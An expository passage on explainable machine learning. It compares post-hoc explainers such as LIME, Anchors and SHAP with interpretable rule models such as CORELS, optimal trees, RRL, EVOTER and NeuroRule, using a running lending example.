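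Rudin's example of an incomplete explanation is the saliency map, which highlights the parts of an image that influenced a classifier. For one picture, the maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" looked essentially the same, so they could not show why the network would choose either label. Demonstrations that show only the map for the correct label hide this problem.

A false explanation has a counterexample, which someone who can query the model may find. Whether an explanation is incomplete depends on the reader's question. "Late payment AND high debt" is enough for an applicant who wants to know whether the refusal followed from the policy, but not for one who wants to know how to get the refusal reversed.

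Queries alone can't show how the model computed its output. The lender could apply its policy as two rules or look up each applicant in a stored table of eight answers. Both programs give the same output for every applicant, so no query could distinguish them. LIME and Anchors only query the model, so even with unlimited samples they can't establish that an explanation is faithful to the computation. They can at best establish how outputs depend on inputs.

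### What an anchor rules out

Rudin's doubts about imperfect agreement have a more precise counterpart in a theorem about anchors. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, consider a reader who already knows the model's decision on a case *x*. They ask whether the explanation then restricts how the model could behave on other inputs. Their definition starts from the class *F* of all models that the reader considers possible, such as all decision trees, and narrows it twice:

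- F_predict contains the models in *F* that give *x* the same output as the real model.
- F_explain contains the models in F_predict for which the explanation is also valid. For an anchor, this means that the rule has the stated precision.

Let *S* be a random sample of *n* inputs, and let F_predict|S and F_explain|S be the sets of output patterns that the two classes can produce on the sample. The explanation is informative if

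P(F_explain|S ⊊ F_predict|S) > 0

The symbol ⊊ means that the left-hand set lacks at least one pattern in the right-hand set, so there must be some chance of drawing a sample on which the explanation rules out a pattern that was possible before.

The lender's three yes-or-no traits give eight kinds of applicant, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible policies, of which 128 refuse the applicant with all three traits. If the reader learns that the anchor "late payment AND high debt" has a precision of 1, one more decision is fixed and 64 policies remain. Suppose the reader instead learns that "late payment" has a precision of exactly 0.75, with all eight kinds equally common. Then exactly one of the three other kinds of applicant with a late payment must be approved, and the four kinds without one can get any decision, so 3 × 16 = 48 policies remain. The less precise anchor rules out more policies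 because it covers more applicants.

This changes when features are numbers, such as income, and exceptions can be arbitrarily small. For data of this kind, with a probability density that is positive everywhere, Günther and colleagues prove three results:

- Anchors with a precision strictly between 0 and 1 are uninformative if *F* contains trees of unlimited depth.
- Anchors of any precision are informative if the trees in *F* have at most a fixed depth.
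- Anchors with a precision of 1 are informative even for trees of unlimited depth.

The proof of the first result constructs a tree that fits both the anchor and any chosen decisions for a finite list of other people. Suppose the anchor for a refusal is "debt above 10,000", with a precision of 0.95. The construction starts with a tree that refuses everyone. It then draws a tiny box around each person on the list who should be accepted, and accepts everyone inside. The boxes are small enough that together they hold less than 5% of the people the anchor covers. Finally, the tree accepts people in a further region, away from the explained applicant and the rest of the list, until exactly 5% of the people the anchor covers are accepted. The anchor is valid for this tree, and the tree gives everyone on the list the chosen decision. This works for any finite list and any decisions, so the anchor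 doesn't rule out any combination of decisions for the other people.

A precision of 1 leaves no room for the boxes, so everyone on the list whom the anchor covers must be refused. A depth limit also restricts the construction, because a tree of depth *K* has at most 2^K outcomes and each box uses some of them. If a sample is complicated enough to need them all, none is left for adjusting the share of exceptions, and some patterns become incompatible with the anchor.

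Reading several anchors does not help, because the first result also holds for any finite number of anchors that do not overlap. Similarly, SHAP values are uninformative for trees of unlimited depth, and even for sums of such trees that each use only one feature. These sums have no interactions between features, so interactions are not the cause.

The first version of the paper, from August 2025, defined information by how well each class of models could fit random labels. The November 2026 revision strengthens the negative results, because any explanation that is uninformative under its new definition is also uninformative under the earlier one.

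### What the theorem leaves open

The definition counts only what an explanation rules out with certainty. Suppose "debt above 10,000" has a precision of 0.95, and 100 new applicants who satisfy it are drawn at random from the distribution used to define that precision. The probability that the lender accepts all of them is 0.05^100, which is effectively zero. Under the theorem, that pattern still counts as possible because some tree produces it. An anchor that is uninformative in this sense can therefore still predict the lender's decisions very reliably. Günther and colleagues leave conclusions that hold only with high probability to future work.

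Unlimited depth also assumes that the reader knows no limit on the model's size. A deployed model is finite, and its developer usually knows its size. If the developer publishes a limit on the depth, the theorem no longer shows that anchors are uninformative. But an anchor counts as informative if it rules out anything at all, and it may rule out very little. A forest of 100 trees, each at most 10 questions deep, is equivalent to a single tree at most 1,000 questions deep. Such a tree could have 2¹⁰⁰⁰ outcomes, enough for a great many boxes. A limit of four questions would restrict the model far more, but a tree that small has at most 16 outcomes and is easy to read, so the company could publish the tree itself. Günther and colleagues informally conjecture that a model has useful local explanations for every input only if it is already simple, which is close to Rudin's view.

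The other way to make an anchor informative is to reach a precision of 1. Only a formal proof can confirm that precision, because any sample may leave out a rare exception.

An explanation can be informative or faithful to the computation without being both. "Late payment AND new job" rules out half of the remaining policies the lender might be using, although it is not one of the lender's rules. "The lender refused because it refused" is perfectly faithful but doesn't rule out any policies.

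### Explanations as idealizations

Some critics go further than Rudin and describe post-hoc explanations as rationalizations. In 2021, Babic, Gerke, Evgeniou and Cohen called them "fool's gold" because they give people a false impression of understanding the model. *Justifiability and AI* (Babic, Cohen and Savulescu, 2026) still mentions the criticism that such explanations are rationalizations.

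Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, replies by comparing explanations like LIME's to scientific models. Fleisher grants that LIME's linear model computes something different from the black box and sometimes makes different predictions. But scientific models often have both defects and still help people understand the world. The ideal gas law treats molecules as if they did not interact. A more accurate equation includes their interactions, but the simpler law is close to the truth under well-understood conditions, and it shows that the interactions hardly matter there. A model of why vampire bats share food departs much further from reality by assuming an infinite population that reproduces asexually, which makes the long-term benefit of sharing easier to see.

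Fleisher argues that LIME simplifies in the same useful ways. A person could calculate its linear model by hand. Its zero weights mark features that make no important difference. Because it focuses on small changes to the case, it can identify changes an applicant might realistically make, such as a modest increase in income.

This is a good answer to the claim that any falsehood disqualifies an explanation, but it doesn't show that LIME's particular falsehoods are harmless. Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, describes a Dutch model of nitrogen pollution that assumed that nitrogen from roads spread only five kilometres and that nitrogen from farms travelled much further. The assumption made the calculations easier but placed too much of the blame on farms, and the institute later removed it. Fleisher allows an idealized model to leave out or distort even real influences, as the bat model does,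 if that brings out the pattern people are interested in. Sullivan tries out a stricter theory, on which a model may distort only what makes no difference to the result.

Sullivan considers several tests of whether an explanation meets this condition. The strictest requires the explanation to match the black box on every input, which LIME's explanations do not do. Another, called elimination, requires the decision to stay the same when one removes the features that the explanation treats as irrelevant. For the lender, LIME gives debt a weight of zero. This explanation passes for the applicant with all three traits, whom the lender would still refuse without the high debt. It fails for an accepted applicant who has only a late payment, because adding high debt would lead to a refusal. Passing the test does not prove that the explanation is faithful to the computation, since debt was a condition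 in the rule that led to the first applicant's refusal.

A looser test, the one used for anchors, requires a rule to hold only with a high enough probability. Sullivan considers this suitable for debugging a model, but not for telling someone the actual reason for a decision. Fleisher similarly holds that if a lender tells applicants it refused them because of low income, income must have driven the decision, or the lender has not respected their right to an explanation. The defence therefore works better for researchers studying a model than for people who are owed an explanation.

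*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) argues that approximations can provide insight if they make testable predictions and have a clearly stated scope. Anchors meet these conditions better than LIME, whose weights come with no statement of where they apply. The paper adds that interpretable models are simplifications too. They do simplify the world, since three rules can't capture everything that leads to an arrest. But when a rule model makes the decision, its rules fully describe how it decides. Sullivan separates the question of how an explanation relates to the model from the question of how the model relates to the world, and Rudin's objection concerns only the first. The debate about idealization continues in philosophy journals, for example in Knoks and Raleigh's *Skepticism about Post-hoc Explainability and Idealized Models* (2025).

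Hatherley and colleagues draw less on the philosophy of science. They point out that human experts often give reasons that don't match the process behind their judgements, yet people still rely on them. They also cite a study in which radiologists' accuracy in identifying lung lesions was 4.7 percentage points higher when they saw highlighted image regions as well as the system's output. This is evidence that the highlighting was useful, but not that it was faithful, because it may have directed the radiologists to the right place regardless of what the network did with that part of the image.

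The comparison with experts is also open to doubt. *Explainable AI Does not Provide Reason Explanations* (2025) argues that a decision maker must have recognizable concerns and beliefs for anyone to give its reasons, and that a black box has neither. The paper recommends treating explainers' output as causal explanations, and warns that presenting it as reasons could lead users to rely on it too much.

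### Explanations as leads for debugging

A developer looking for faults can use an explanation that may be wrong, because the developer can check what it suggests. Fleisher cites an example from Ribeiro and colleagues in which a classifier reliably distinguished wolves from huskies, but LIME highlighted the snow in the background instead of the animals. A developer who saw this could test the classifier on pictures of huskies in snow. If the explanation turned out to be wrong, the developer would lose only the time spent on the test. Günther and colleagues agree that an occasional unjustified conclusion may not be a serious problem in debugging or exploratory analysis.

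Rudin objects that explaining a black box with a second model, the explainer, gives the developer two models to troubleshoot. People may also read too much into an explanation that looks harmless. Hatherley and colleagues acknowledge research in which explanations failed to reveal that a model relied on spurious correlations, and a study in which explainers produced reassuring results for untrained models.

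A model's owner can also deliberately make its explanations look harmless. Sullivan cites work by Slack and colleagues (2020), who built classifiers for which LIME and SHAP failed to show the most important feature. Such a classifier can detect the explainer's artificial samples and process them differently from real cases. An auditor who finds nothing suspicious in the explanations therefore can't conclude that the model has no faults, although a developer can confirm a fault that an explanation reveals.

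## Training a rule model to make the decisions

A company that lets a rule model decide can see from the rules which features act together, without using an explainer. Each rule is a conjunction, a set of conditions joined by AND, and for yes-or-no features a conjunction is a product. For example, "late payment AND high debt" is L × D, a term that a linear explanation does not include. The rule model computes this product when it makes the decision, so nobody has to estimate the interaction from samples and risk missing it because of which samples they chose.

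To work out the interactions in the whole model, a reader needs all the rules, because overlapping rules can create interactions or cancel them. In a rule list, each rule also depends on those above it. If p₁ and p₂ are 1 when the conditions of the first and second rules hold, and both rules lead to a refusal, the list computes

p₁ + (1 − p₁) × p₂

This formula is exact for every applicant. With the lender's two rules it reduces to L × D + N × (1 − D).

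Good rules are hard to find because a condition is either in a rule or not, so training can't adjust it in small steps as it adjusts a neural network's weights. Traditional tree-growing methods such as CART and C4.5 are greedy, meaning they pick one question at a time, whichever looks best at that point. Suppose the training data contain the lender's eight kinds of applicant in equal numbers, with the lender's decisions as the correct answers. A greedy method starts with late payment or new job, because debt alone doesn't help predict refusals. It then needs a tree with six outcomes, although a tree that starts with debt needs only four.

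Rudin warns that on larger problems, greedy methods might use 200 conditions where 5 would give the same accuracy. When a model built this way performs badly, it is also hard to tell whether rules don't suit the problem or the search missed good rules.

### Exact search with CORELS

CORELS, short for Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists, removes that doubt by searching for the best list and proving that no other list beats it. Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, define the cost of a list as

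R = (share of training cases misclassified) + λ × (number of rules)

The number λ is the penalty for each rule. At λ = 0.01, another rule is worth adding only if it corrects more than 1% of the training cases. The penalty is the same no matter how many conditions a rule has.

A preliminary step combines yes-or-no features into candidate conditions. For the Florida records behind the dispute over COMPAS, 13 features gave about 122 candidates, each using at most two features. CORELS then chooses which candidates to use and in what order.

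For the lender at λ = 0.01, accepting everyone gives a penalized error of 0.5, because half the decisions are wrong. The best one-rule list gives 0.25 + 0.01 = 0.26. The lender's own two-rule list makes no mistakes and gives 0.02. Every two-rule list that makes no mistakes checks debt in both rules, so an exact search recovers this feature, which a greedy search leaves until later.

Evaluating every list would take far too long, so CORELS uses branch and bound, a way of discarding whole families of lists at once. It works with prefixes, which are the opening rules of a list without its default line:

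1. The program takes a prefix from a queue, which at first holds only the empty prefix. It sets each rule's prediction to the most common outcome among the training cases that the rule decides.
2. It computes a lower bound on the cost, namely the share of cases that the prefix already gets wrong plus λ for each rule. If this is no lower than the cost of the best complete list so far, it discards the prefix and every list that begins with it.
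3. Otherwise it completes the prefix with a default prediction, and keeps the result if it is the best list so far.
4. It adds to the queue every prefix that extends this one by a single rule.

Step 2 is safe because the first matching rule decides, so later rules cannot correct an earlier mistake. Suppose the search has found the lender's list, which has an objective value of 0.02 (lower is better), and next considers lists that begin with "IF new job THEN refuse". That rule wrongly refuses people with high debt and a new job but no late payment, who make up one eighth of the data. Every list that begins this way has an objective value of at least 0.125 + 0.01 = 0.135, so the program can discard them all without looking at their other rules. Once the queue is empty, the program has evaluated or ruled out every list, which proves that the best list it found is optimal. The order in which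 it takes prefixes from the queue affects its speed but, as *Learning Hybrid Interpretable Models* (2023) points out, not the optimal objective value.

CORELS uses further bounds to shrink the search. Every rule in an optimal list must correctly classify at least a share λ of the training cases, since dropping a rule that does less would lower the objective. Prefixes with the same rules in a different order together cover the same cases, so CORELS keeps only the best order. If some people have identical features but different outcomes, any model must misclassify at least the smaller group, so CORELS adds these unavoidable errors to the bound.

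On the Florida data, the last of these mattered most. Without it, the program ran more than 180 times as long as the full version before running out of memory at about 250 gigabytes. On records of people New York police had stopped and frisked, the bound on reordering mattered most.

CORELS, using all its bounds, examined 28 million prefixes for the Florida problem in about 36 seconds on a laptop. Angelino and colleagues estimate that evaluating every list of up to five rules would take nine hours, and every list of up to ten rules 21 million years. CORELS usually found the best list within a second or so and spent the rest of the time proving it was the best.

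Lowering the penalty per rule, λ, makes the optimal list harder to find. On the New York records, reducing λ from 0.04 to 0.0025 lengthened the optimal list from two rules to between six and ten and increased the running time from 0.6 seconds to about 27 minutes.

### The rearrest list and what the proof covers

Rudin offers the rearrest list described earlier, which CORELS produced, as an alternative to COMPAS. In full, it reads:

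```
IF age 18 to 20 AND male           THEN predict arrest
ELSE IF age 21 to 23 AND 2 or 3 priors  THEN predict arrest
ELSE IF more than 3 priors         THEN predict arrest
ELSE                               predict no arrest
```

The rules make it easy to see how age, sex and priors (earlier offences) interact. At 19, with no priors, the model predicts arrest for a man but not for a woman. At 30, sex makes no difference. With two priors, the model predicts arrest at 22 but not at 24. With more than three, it predicts arrest at any age and for either sex. A single weight for each of age, sex and priors could not express these interactions.

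When Angelino and colleagues trained CORELS on ten overlapping portions of the data, it returned nearly the same rules each time. They also ran it with race among the candidate conditions, and no optimal list used race. Because the list is the model, a reader can see that the model doesn't use race, which is stronger evidence than a surrogate could give about COMPAS. Leaving out race doesn't make the list fair, because, like COMPAS, it wrongly predicts rearrest more often for Black defendants than for white ones.

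The proof was meant to let people determine, before they resort to a black box, whether a sufficiently accurate transparent model exists. It answers that question only for lists built from the supplied conditions, at the chosen λ, and on the training data. CORELS accepts only yes-or-no inputs, so the researchers had to divide age into bands beforehand, and other bands might have produced a better list. CORELS also does not estimate causes, so an optimal prediction rule does not show what would reduce reoffending.

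Other rule lists can be nearly as good as the optimal one. *Computing the Collection of Good Models for Rule Lists* (2022) extends CORELS to find every list whose objective value is near the minimum. If these lists use different features, the reason a person receives for a decision depends partly on which list the company picked.

When many features are strongly correlated, CORELS may take too long to prove that a list is optimal. *Fairwashing* (2019) notes that on data with many features, CORELS may stop at a preset limit and return a list that isn't optimal. The bounds on the prefixes still in the queue then limit how much better the best list could be.

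### Exact search for trees

Most of the recent work on exact search concerns decision trees. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) finds that optimal trees have attracted more sustained research than any other sparse, interpretable model of this kind. The survey also describes exact methods that penalize each condition, instead of each rule, in a rule set or list.

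Branch and bound works for trees too. A program divides the possible trees into groups, computes the best result each group could achieve, and discards groups that cannot beat the best tree so far. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) describes DL8.5, a program that also stores and reuses intermediate results, because different sequences of questions can lead to the same set of training cases.

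*Near Optimal Decision Trees in a SPLIT Second* (2025) observes that greedy choices do the most harm near the root and little near the outcomes. Its compromise, SPLIT, therefore tries every combination of questions down to a chosen depth and uses a greedy method to finish each branch. For the lender, a depth of one is enough. SPLIT would try each trait as the first question and choose debt, because the greedy method then needs only one more question on each side. *Anytime Optimal Decision Tree Learning with Continuous Features* (2026) handles numeric features, such as income, with a search that can return its best tree so far whenever the user stops it.

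Exact methods may gain little over greedy ones. *What Do Differentiable Rule Learners Need?* (2026) notes that greedy methods often turned out to be at or near the optimum once researchers could compute it, and predicts that better search will have trouble beating them consistently. This is consistent with the lender's example, where the greedy tree makes no mistakes but is longer than necessary. For someone who mainly wants accuracy, a greedy tree may be enough, and the main benefit of an exact method is then knowing that nothing much better was available.

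### Gradient training with RRL

Exact search becomes slow as the number of candidate conditions grows. Neural networks avoid this problem because gradient descent adjusts all their weights at once to reduce the error. In *Scalable Rule-Based Representation Learning for Interpretable Classification*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) use gradient descent to learn rules. Their model, the Rule-based Representation Learner (RRL), is the type that Chen and colleagues trained on Lending Club loans.

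An RRL has three kinds of layer. The first compares each numeric feature with a set of randomly chosen bounds, which gives yes-or-no inputs such as "balance above 1,757". The middle layers contain AND units and OR units, and the last layer adds up their outputs. Each AND unit has a weight *w* between 0 and 1 for every input *x*, and computes the product

AND(x, w) = ∏ (1 − w × (1 − x))

over all its inputs. If an input's weight is 0, its factor is 1 and the unit ignores it. If the weight is 1, the factor is *x* itself. Weights of 1, 1 and 0 for late payment, high debt and new job give L × D, which is exactly the lender's first rule. The matching formula for an OR unit is 1 − ∏ (1 − w × x).

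Stacking the layers allows both ORs of ANDs and ANDs of ORs, which can make rules much shorter. A rule that requires at least one condition from each of ten pairs takes 20 conditions as an AND of ORs. As an OR of ANDs, it takes 10,240, because it needs a separate ten-condition AND for each of the 1,024 ways to pick one condition from every pair.

The product formula has a practical flaw. Gradient descent needs to know how the output responds to each weight, and for one weight *w* with input *x* the answer is

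(x − 1) × (the product of all the other factors)

Multiplying many numbers between 0 and 1 gives a result close to 0, which causes the vanishing gradient problem. Suppose a unit has 100 inputs, none of the conditions holds, and every weight is 0.1, so that each factor is 0.9. The gradient for each weight is then about 0.00003 in size, too small to guide training.

To avoid it, Wang and colleagues pass the product *v* through the function

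P(v) = 1 / (1 − log v)

which is still 1 when *v* is 1 and approaches 0 as *v* does, but much more slowly. In the same example the response rises to about 0.008, some 280 times as large. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Interpretable Rules for Scalable Data Representation and Classification*, later replaced these units with a version that runs faster and takes less memory.

A rule either includes a condition or doesn't, so a weight of 0.4 has no meaning in a rule. RRL therefore uses a model with continuous weights only for training. It makes decisions with a discrete version of the model, which rounds the weights of the logical units to 0 or 1 at a threshold of 0.5.

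Training only the continuous version and rounding its weights at the end is risky because the rounded version can behave differently. For example, with weights of 0.6 for late payment and 0.4 for high debt, the continuous AND unit gives 0.6 to someone with only a late payment and 0.4 to someone with only high debt. Rounding the weights to 1 and 0 removes debt from the rule, so the unit then gives these two people 1 and 0.

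Training the discrete version directly doesn't work either. The straight-through estimator, the usual method for training networks with rounded weights, computes gradients at the rounded values. Every factor is then 0 or 1, so the gradient for one condition is zero whenever any other condition in the rule is unmet. For a long rule this happens on most cases, and those cases give no training signal.

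Gradient grafting combines the two versions in one update:

new weights = old weights − η × (∂loss/∂output, from the discrete model) × (∂output/∂weights, from the continuous model)

Here η is the learning rate, which sets the step size. The first derivative shows the direction in which the discrete model's decisions need to move, and the second shows which continuous weights would move them. Because the loss is computed from the discrete model, training improves the rules that will make the decisions.

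A small example, without the last layer, has an AND unit with weights of 0.9 for late payment and 0.45 for high debt. Rounding the weights gives the rule "late payment". Suppose the lender should accept an applicant who has a late payment but not high debt. The discrete model outputs 1, a refusal, so its output should fall. The example uses a loss derivative of 1. In the continuous model, a small increase in the debt weight lowers the output by the same amount, so the derivative of the output with respect to that weight is −1. With η = 0.1, the new debt weight is 0.45 − 0.1 × 1 × (−1) = 0.55. This rounds to 1, and the rule becomes "late payment AND high debt". The straight-through estimator would also work here because late payment, the only other condition, holds, but it fails on longer rules.

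The grafted product is not the true gradient of either model, so the evidence for using it comes from experiments. On the three data sets for which Wang and colleagues plot the training loss, grafting converged faster and more steadily than the alternatives, and the straight-through estimator did not converge at all. In their 2023 paper, they report that the outputs of the two versions differ more with each layer, which makes grafting more likely to fail in deep models. To fix this, they feed each continuous layer the discrete output of the layer before it and graft the gradient at every layer.

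The last layer treats each learned rule as a new yes-or-no feature. It multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results for each class and chooses the class with the highest total. Rules with one condition can capture simple effects, which leaves the longer rules for interactions. In a model that predicts whether a bank's customers will open a deposit account, the rule with the largest weight covers married customers with a balance between about −120 and 2,600 who had fewer than five calls in the current campaign and said yes in an earlier one. That rule is exact, but it is only one of many that contribute to the total, so an RRL is harder to read than a list in which one rule decides.

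RRL gives no proof that its rules are the best possible. Training also takes longer than a CORELS run on a small problem. On a graphics processor, it took from 16 seconds for a table of 178 wines to seven and a half hours for 70,000 pictures of clothing. On 11 of the 13 data sets, the rules had fewer than 13 conditions on average.

### Evolution with EVOTER

CORELS and RRL both turn numbers into yes-or-no conditions before combining them. EVOTER, the evolutionary method of Shahrzad and colleagues, allows conditions that compare a feature with a constant or another feature, multiply a feature by a coefficient, raise it to a power, or use its value from an earlier time. A lender's model could use the condition "debt > 0.4 × income", or compare this month's balance with the balance three months ago. The first condition is an interaction, since the amount of debt that triggers it depends on income.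 A model limited to fixed cut-offs would need many rules to approximate that sloping boundary.

So many conditions are possible that nobody could list them in advance for an exact search. EVOTER instead starts with a population of rule sets, scores each on the task, and breeds new ones from the better performers. It picks two parents by tournament, meaning that a few candidates compete and the best wins, and combines them in one of three ways, chosen at random:

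- Single-point crossover takes the rules above some point in one parent and adds the rules below some point in the other. The child can have more or fewer rules than either parent.
- Uniform crossover picks the rule at each position from one parent or the other, and adds the leftover rules of the longer parent.
- Combine-rules crossover copies one parent, then finds a rule in each parent with the same outcome and adds the conditions of one to the other.

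The last kind can create an interaction in a single step. If one parent has "late payment → refuse" and the other has "high debt → refuse", the child can have "late payment AND high debt → refuse", even if neither parent was close to the lender's policy.

Mutations then make small random changes. They can alter a threshold, an operator or a time lag, add or remove a condition, change a rule's outcome, or add, delete or reorder whole rules. EVOTER rejects any mutation that would make a rule contradictory or redundant. If a rule already requires an age above 65, adding "age below 50" would be contradictory, because nobody could meet both conditions. Adding "race is not Hispanic" to a rule that already requires "race is Asian" would be redundant. These checks keep the search from testing rules that can't fire and spare the reader needless conditions.

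A rule can be free of contradictions and still never apply to anyone in the data. EVOTER therefore counts how often each rule's conditions are met, and it does not carry a rule into the next generation if that count is zero. Without this pruning, evolved programs tend to accumulate useless parts, a problem known as bloat. Readers can also use the counts to see which rules apply most often.

The default rule also helps the search. Evolution often makes the most common answer the default early on, so the other rules only have to describe exceptions. For the lender, the default would be to accept, and the exceptions would be the two grounds for refusal.

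Evolution needs only a score for the whole rule set, so it can learn what to do as well as what to predict, even if no record shows the correct action. Shahrzad and colleagues evolved rules for choosing diabetes treatments and for balancing a pole on a moving cart. Because the search relies on random changes, it cannot prove that its rules are the best available, and a second run may return different ones. A company that chooses EVOTER over CORELS gives up that proof in exchange for more expressive conditions.

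### Evolving rules to match a neural network

A rule model can also learn from a black box instead of from recorded outcomes. Training one model on the outputs of another is called distillation. In *NeuroRule*, Kodavanti, Shahrzad and Miikkulainen (2026) train a small neural network on medical records, then use EVOTER's method, without the time lags, to evolve rules that imitate it. They score each rule set by the share of cases on which it gives the same answer as the network.

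Rule sets evolved for agreement alone grew long, so Kodavanti and colleagues added a second objective, to use as few conditions as possible. The program scores the two objectives separately and favours rule sets that no other rule set beats on one objective without doing worse on the other. This keeps a range of compromises between agreement and length. Each run evolved a population of 100 rule sets for 200 generations.

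The three data sets concern breast cancer, heart disease and diabetes. For each, Kodavanti and colleagues trained the network on patients with typical values (the middle 80%, 90% or 95% of the data) and set aside those with extreme values. They then measured accuracy on typical patients withheld from training and on the extreme ones. The table shows averages over ten runs for rules evolved with both objectives. The last two columns give the number of conditions in a rule set without and with the brevity objective.

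| Data | Middle share | Typical patients: network | Typical patients: rules | Extreme patients: network | Extreme patients: rules | Conditions, agreement only | Conditions, with brevity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 80% | 100.0% | 94.7% | 75.9% | 92.5% | 38.6 | 1.5 |
| Breast cancer | 90% | 97.9% | 96.1% | 88.7% | 93.7% | 73.3 | 1.9 |
| Breast cancer | 95% | 92.5% | 91.8% | 98.7% | 93.0% | 64.4 | 2.5 |
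| Heart disease | 80% | 88.8% | 89.3% | 77.7% | 84.8% | 132.4 | 7.0 |
| Heart disease | 90% | 88.0% | 86.8% | 74.4% | 83.1% | 75.0 | 6.5 |
| Heart disease | 95% | 90.2% | 88.5% | 71.9% | 84.4% | 117.0 | 5.1 |
| Diabetes | 80% | 74.9% | 72.4% | 69.2% | 69.8% | 102.9 | 5.8 |
| Diabetes | 90% | 72.6% | 71.6% | 69.7% | 70.7% | 101.2 | 13.9 |
| Diabetes | 95% | 72.6% | 71.3% | 71.7% | 71.2% | 196.8 | 10.1 |

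The network was more accurate on typical patients in eight of the nine rows, usually by a point or two, but the rules were more accurate on extreme patients in seven of the nine, by as much as 16.6 points. Kodavanti and colleagues suggest that short rules capture general principles, while the network also fits details that don't carry over to unusual patients.

The shorter rule sets were almost as accurate as rules evolved for agreement alone. They did better in eight of the 18 comparisons, worse in nine and equally well in one, and the difference was never more than 2.3 points. But very short rule sets can represent few interactions between features, and a rule set with a single condition represents none. The breast cancer rules at the 80% split had 1.5 conditions on average, so they left out most of any feature combinations the network used there.

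It is less clear that the network was needed. Kodavanti and colleagues argue that it smooths out noise in the medical records and so gives evolution a better target. The results support them when brevity was not an objective, since rules evolved from the network did better than rules evolved directly from the records in 15 of 18 comparisons. When brevity was an objective, they did better in only eight of 18. Penalizing length appears to provide much the same protection against noise, so a company that still has its records could skip the network.

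The network is more useful when the patient records are no longer available. In a further experiment, Kodavanti and colleagues drew random values for each feature within its original range, had the network label these artificial patients, and evolved rules from the labeled set. On typical patients, these rules were 0.7 to 7.5 points less accurate than rules evolved from the network's answers on real patients. Like LIME's default sampler, this procedure draws each feature separately, so many of the artificial patients resemble no real patient. The network's answers for them have little basis in the data, and the rules are evolved from those answers too.

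### When the surrogate becomes the decision maker

According to its subtitle, the NeuroRule paper makes black-box networks explainable, but the accuracies it reports measure how well the rules predict the true diagnoses. The paper doesn't report how often the rules agree with the network, which is the relevant figure for judging them as an explanation of it.

The published accuracies do limit how often the rules and the network could have agreed. In the first row of the table, the rules diagnosed 92.5% of the extreme patients correctly and the network 75.9%, so they disagreed on at least 16.6% of these patients, and the rules' fidelity was at most 83.4%. The rules diagnosed extreme patients much more accurately than the network did, but they misdescribed its decisions for at least about one in six of them.

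Both judgements are correct, because one concerns explaining decisions and the other making them. While the lender uses its own policy, the surrogate "refuse if late payment" wrongly predicts a refusal for someone whose only problem is a late payment. If the lender uses the surrogate to make decisions instead, that person is refused, and "you have a late payment" is the true and complete reason. The disagreement with the old policy is then a decision rather than an error in an explanation, and whether it is a good decision depends on whether such people repay their loans.

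When two models disagree on a yes-or-no question, one of them is right. A distilled model is therefore more accurate than the model it learned from if it is right in more than half of their disagreements. Craven and Shavlik's tree for DNA sequences was right more often than it agreed with its network, so it was better as a classifier than as an explanation. Wang and colleagues object that nothing guarantees the fidelity of a rule model that learns from a complex one. This is a serious fault if the rule model is used to explain the complex one, but not if it makes the decisions itself, because perfect fidelity would only make it repeat all of the complex model's mistakes.

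If a hospital publishes distilled rules but the network still makes the diagnoses, the rules are a surrogate, with all the weaknesses of one. If the rules take over, the network's test results no longer apply, and the hospital has to test the rules against actual diagnoses. This is a problem when the rules were evolved without the original records. A hospital with no labelled cases of its own can measure how often the rules agree with the network, but not whether the rules are right when the two disagree.

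## Reading the reasons off a rule model

When a rule model makes the decisions, the model already contains the reason for each one. In a decision tree, a reader finds the reason by following the path to the decision. The first split in the lender's tree is on debt, and for the applicant with all three traits the path is "high debt, late payment, refuse".

The tree also shows what would have changed the decision. One path to acceptance, "high debt, no late payment", differs from the applicant's data only in the late payment, so the applicant can get the loan by clearing it. The other path, "no high debt, no new job", requires both reducing the debt and staying in the job until it no longer counts as new. *No silver bullet* (Marques-Silva and Ignatiev, 2023) uses the term "contrastive explanation" for a minimal set of features whose change would alter the decision. For a tree, a program can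 list all of these sets in polynomial time, meaning that the time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size.

However, a path depends on how the tree is written as well as on the decisions it makes. In a greedily built tree for the same policy, the applicant's path could read "late payment, new job, refuse". That was a misleading account of the lender's own rules, but it is how this tree reaches the decision. *Efficient & Correct Predictive Equivalence for Decision Trees* (2025) calls two trees predictively equivalent if they give the same output for every input. A company that swaps a tree for an equivalent one changes the reasons it gives without changing any decision.

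### What a rule list leaves unsaid

Each rule in a list silently includes the failure of all the rules above it. The lender could write its policy like this:

```
IF late payment AND high debt  THEN refuse
ELSE IF high debt              THEN accept
ELSE IF new job                THEN refuse
ELSE accept
```

The full reason for a refusal at the new-job line is "new job AND NOT high debt", because nobody with high debt gets that far down the list. Read alone, the line appears to refuse everyone with a new job.

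Marques-Silva and Ignatiev describe a way to recover such reasons by hand. The reader starts with the conditions of the rule that fired. For every earlier rule with a different outcome, the reader adds one condition that kept it from firing. Here the reader adds "NOT high debt" for the rule that accepts people with high debt. The reader adds nothing for the rule above it, because that rule also leads to a refusal.

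This method always gives a correct reason, but the reason may be longer than necessary. One of the lists in the paper begins as follows, with letters for the features and "accept" and "refuse" for the two outputs:

```
IF A AND C             THEN accept
ELSE IF B AND D AND F  THEN refuse
ELSE IF NOT A AND C    THEN accept
ELSE IF D AND F        THEN refuse
```

An applicant with B, D and F, but neither A nor C, is refused by the rule "B AND D AND F". Those conditions don't guarantee a refusal, because someone who also had A and C would be accepted under the top rule. Adding "NOT C" fixes this and makes B unnecessary, since the last rule shown refuses anyone with D and F who reaches it. The reason for the refusal is therefore "D AND F AND NOT C", which differs from the conditions of the rule that fired.

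A reader who instead blocks the top rule with "NOT A" has to keep B, because otherwise "NOT A AND C" could lead to an acceptance. That reason has four conditions, and the reader can't drop any of them. A reason with no removable conditions is therefore not always the shortest.

For long lists, these questions are hard even for a computer. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev prove that it is NP-complete to decide whether any change to a person's features would reverse a list's decision, so no known method is fast for every list. They prove this by turning a logical formula into a list whose decision can change only if some assignment of values makes the formula true. The difficulty hardly matters for a list of three rules, and in practice their solver shortened the reasons from ordinary lists in a small fraction of a second.

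### Rules that vote

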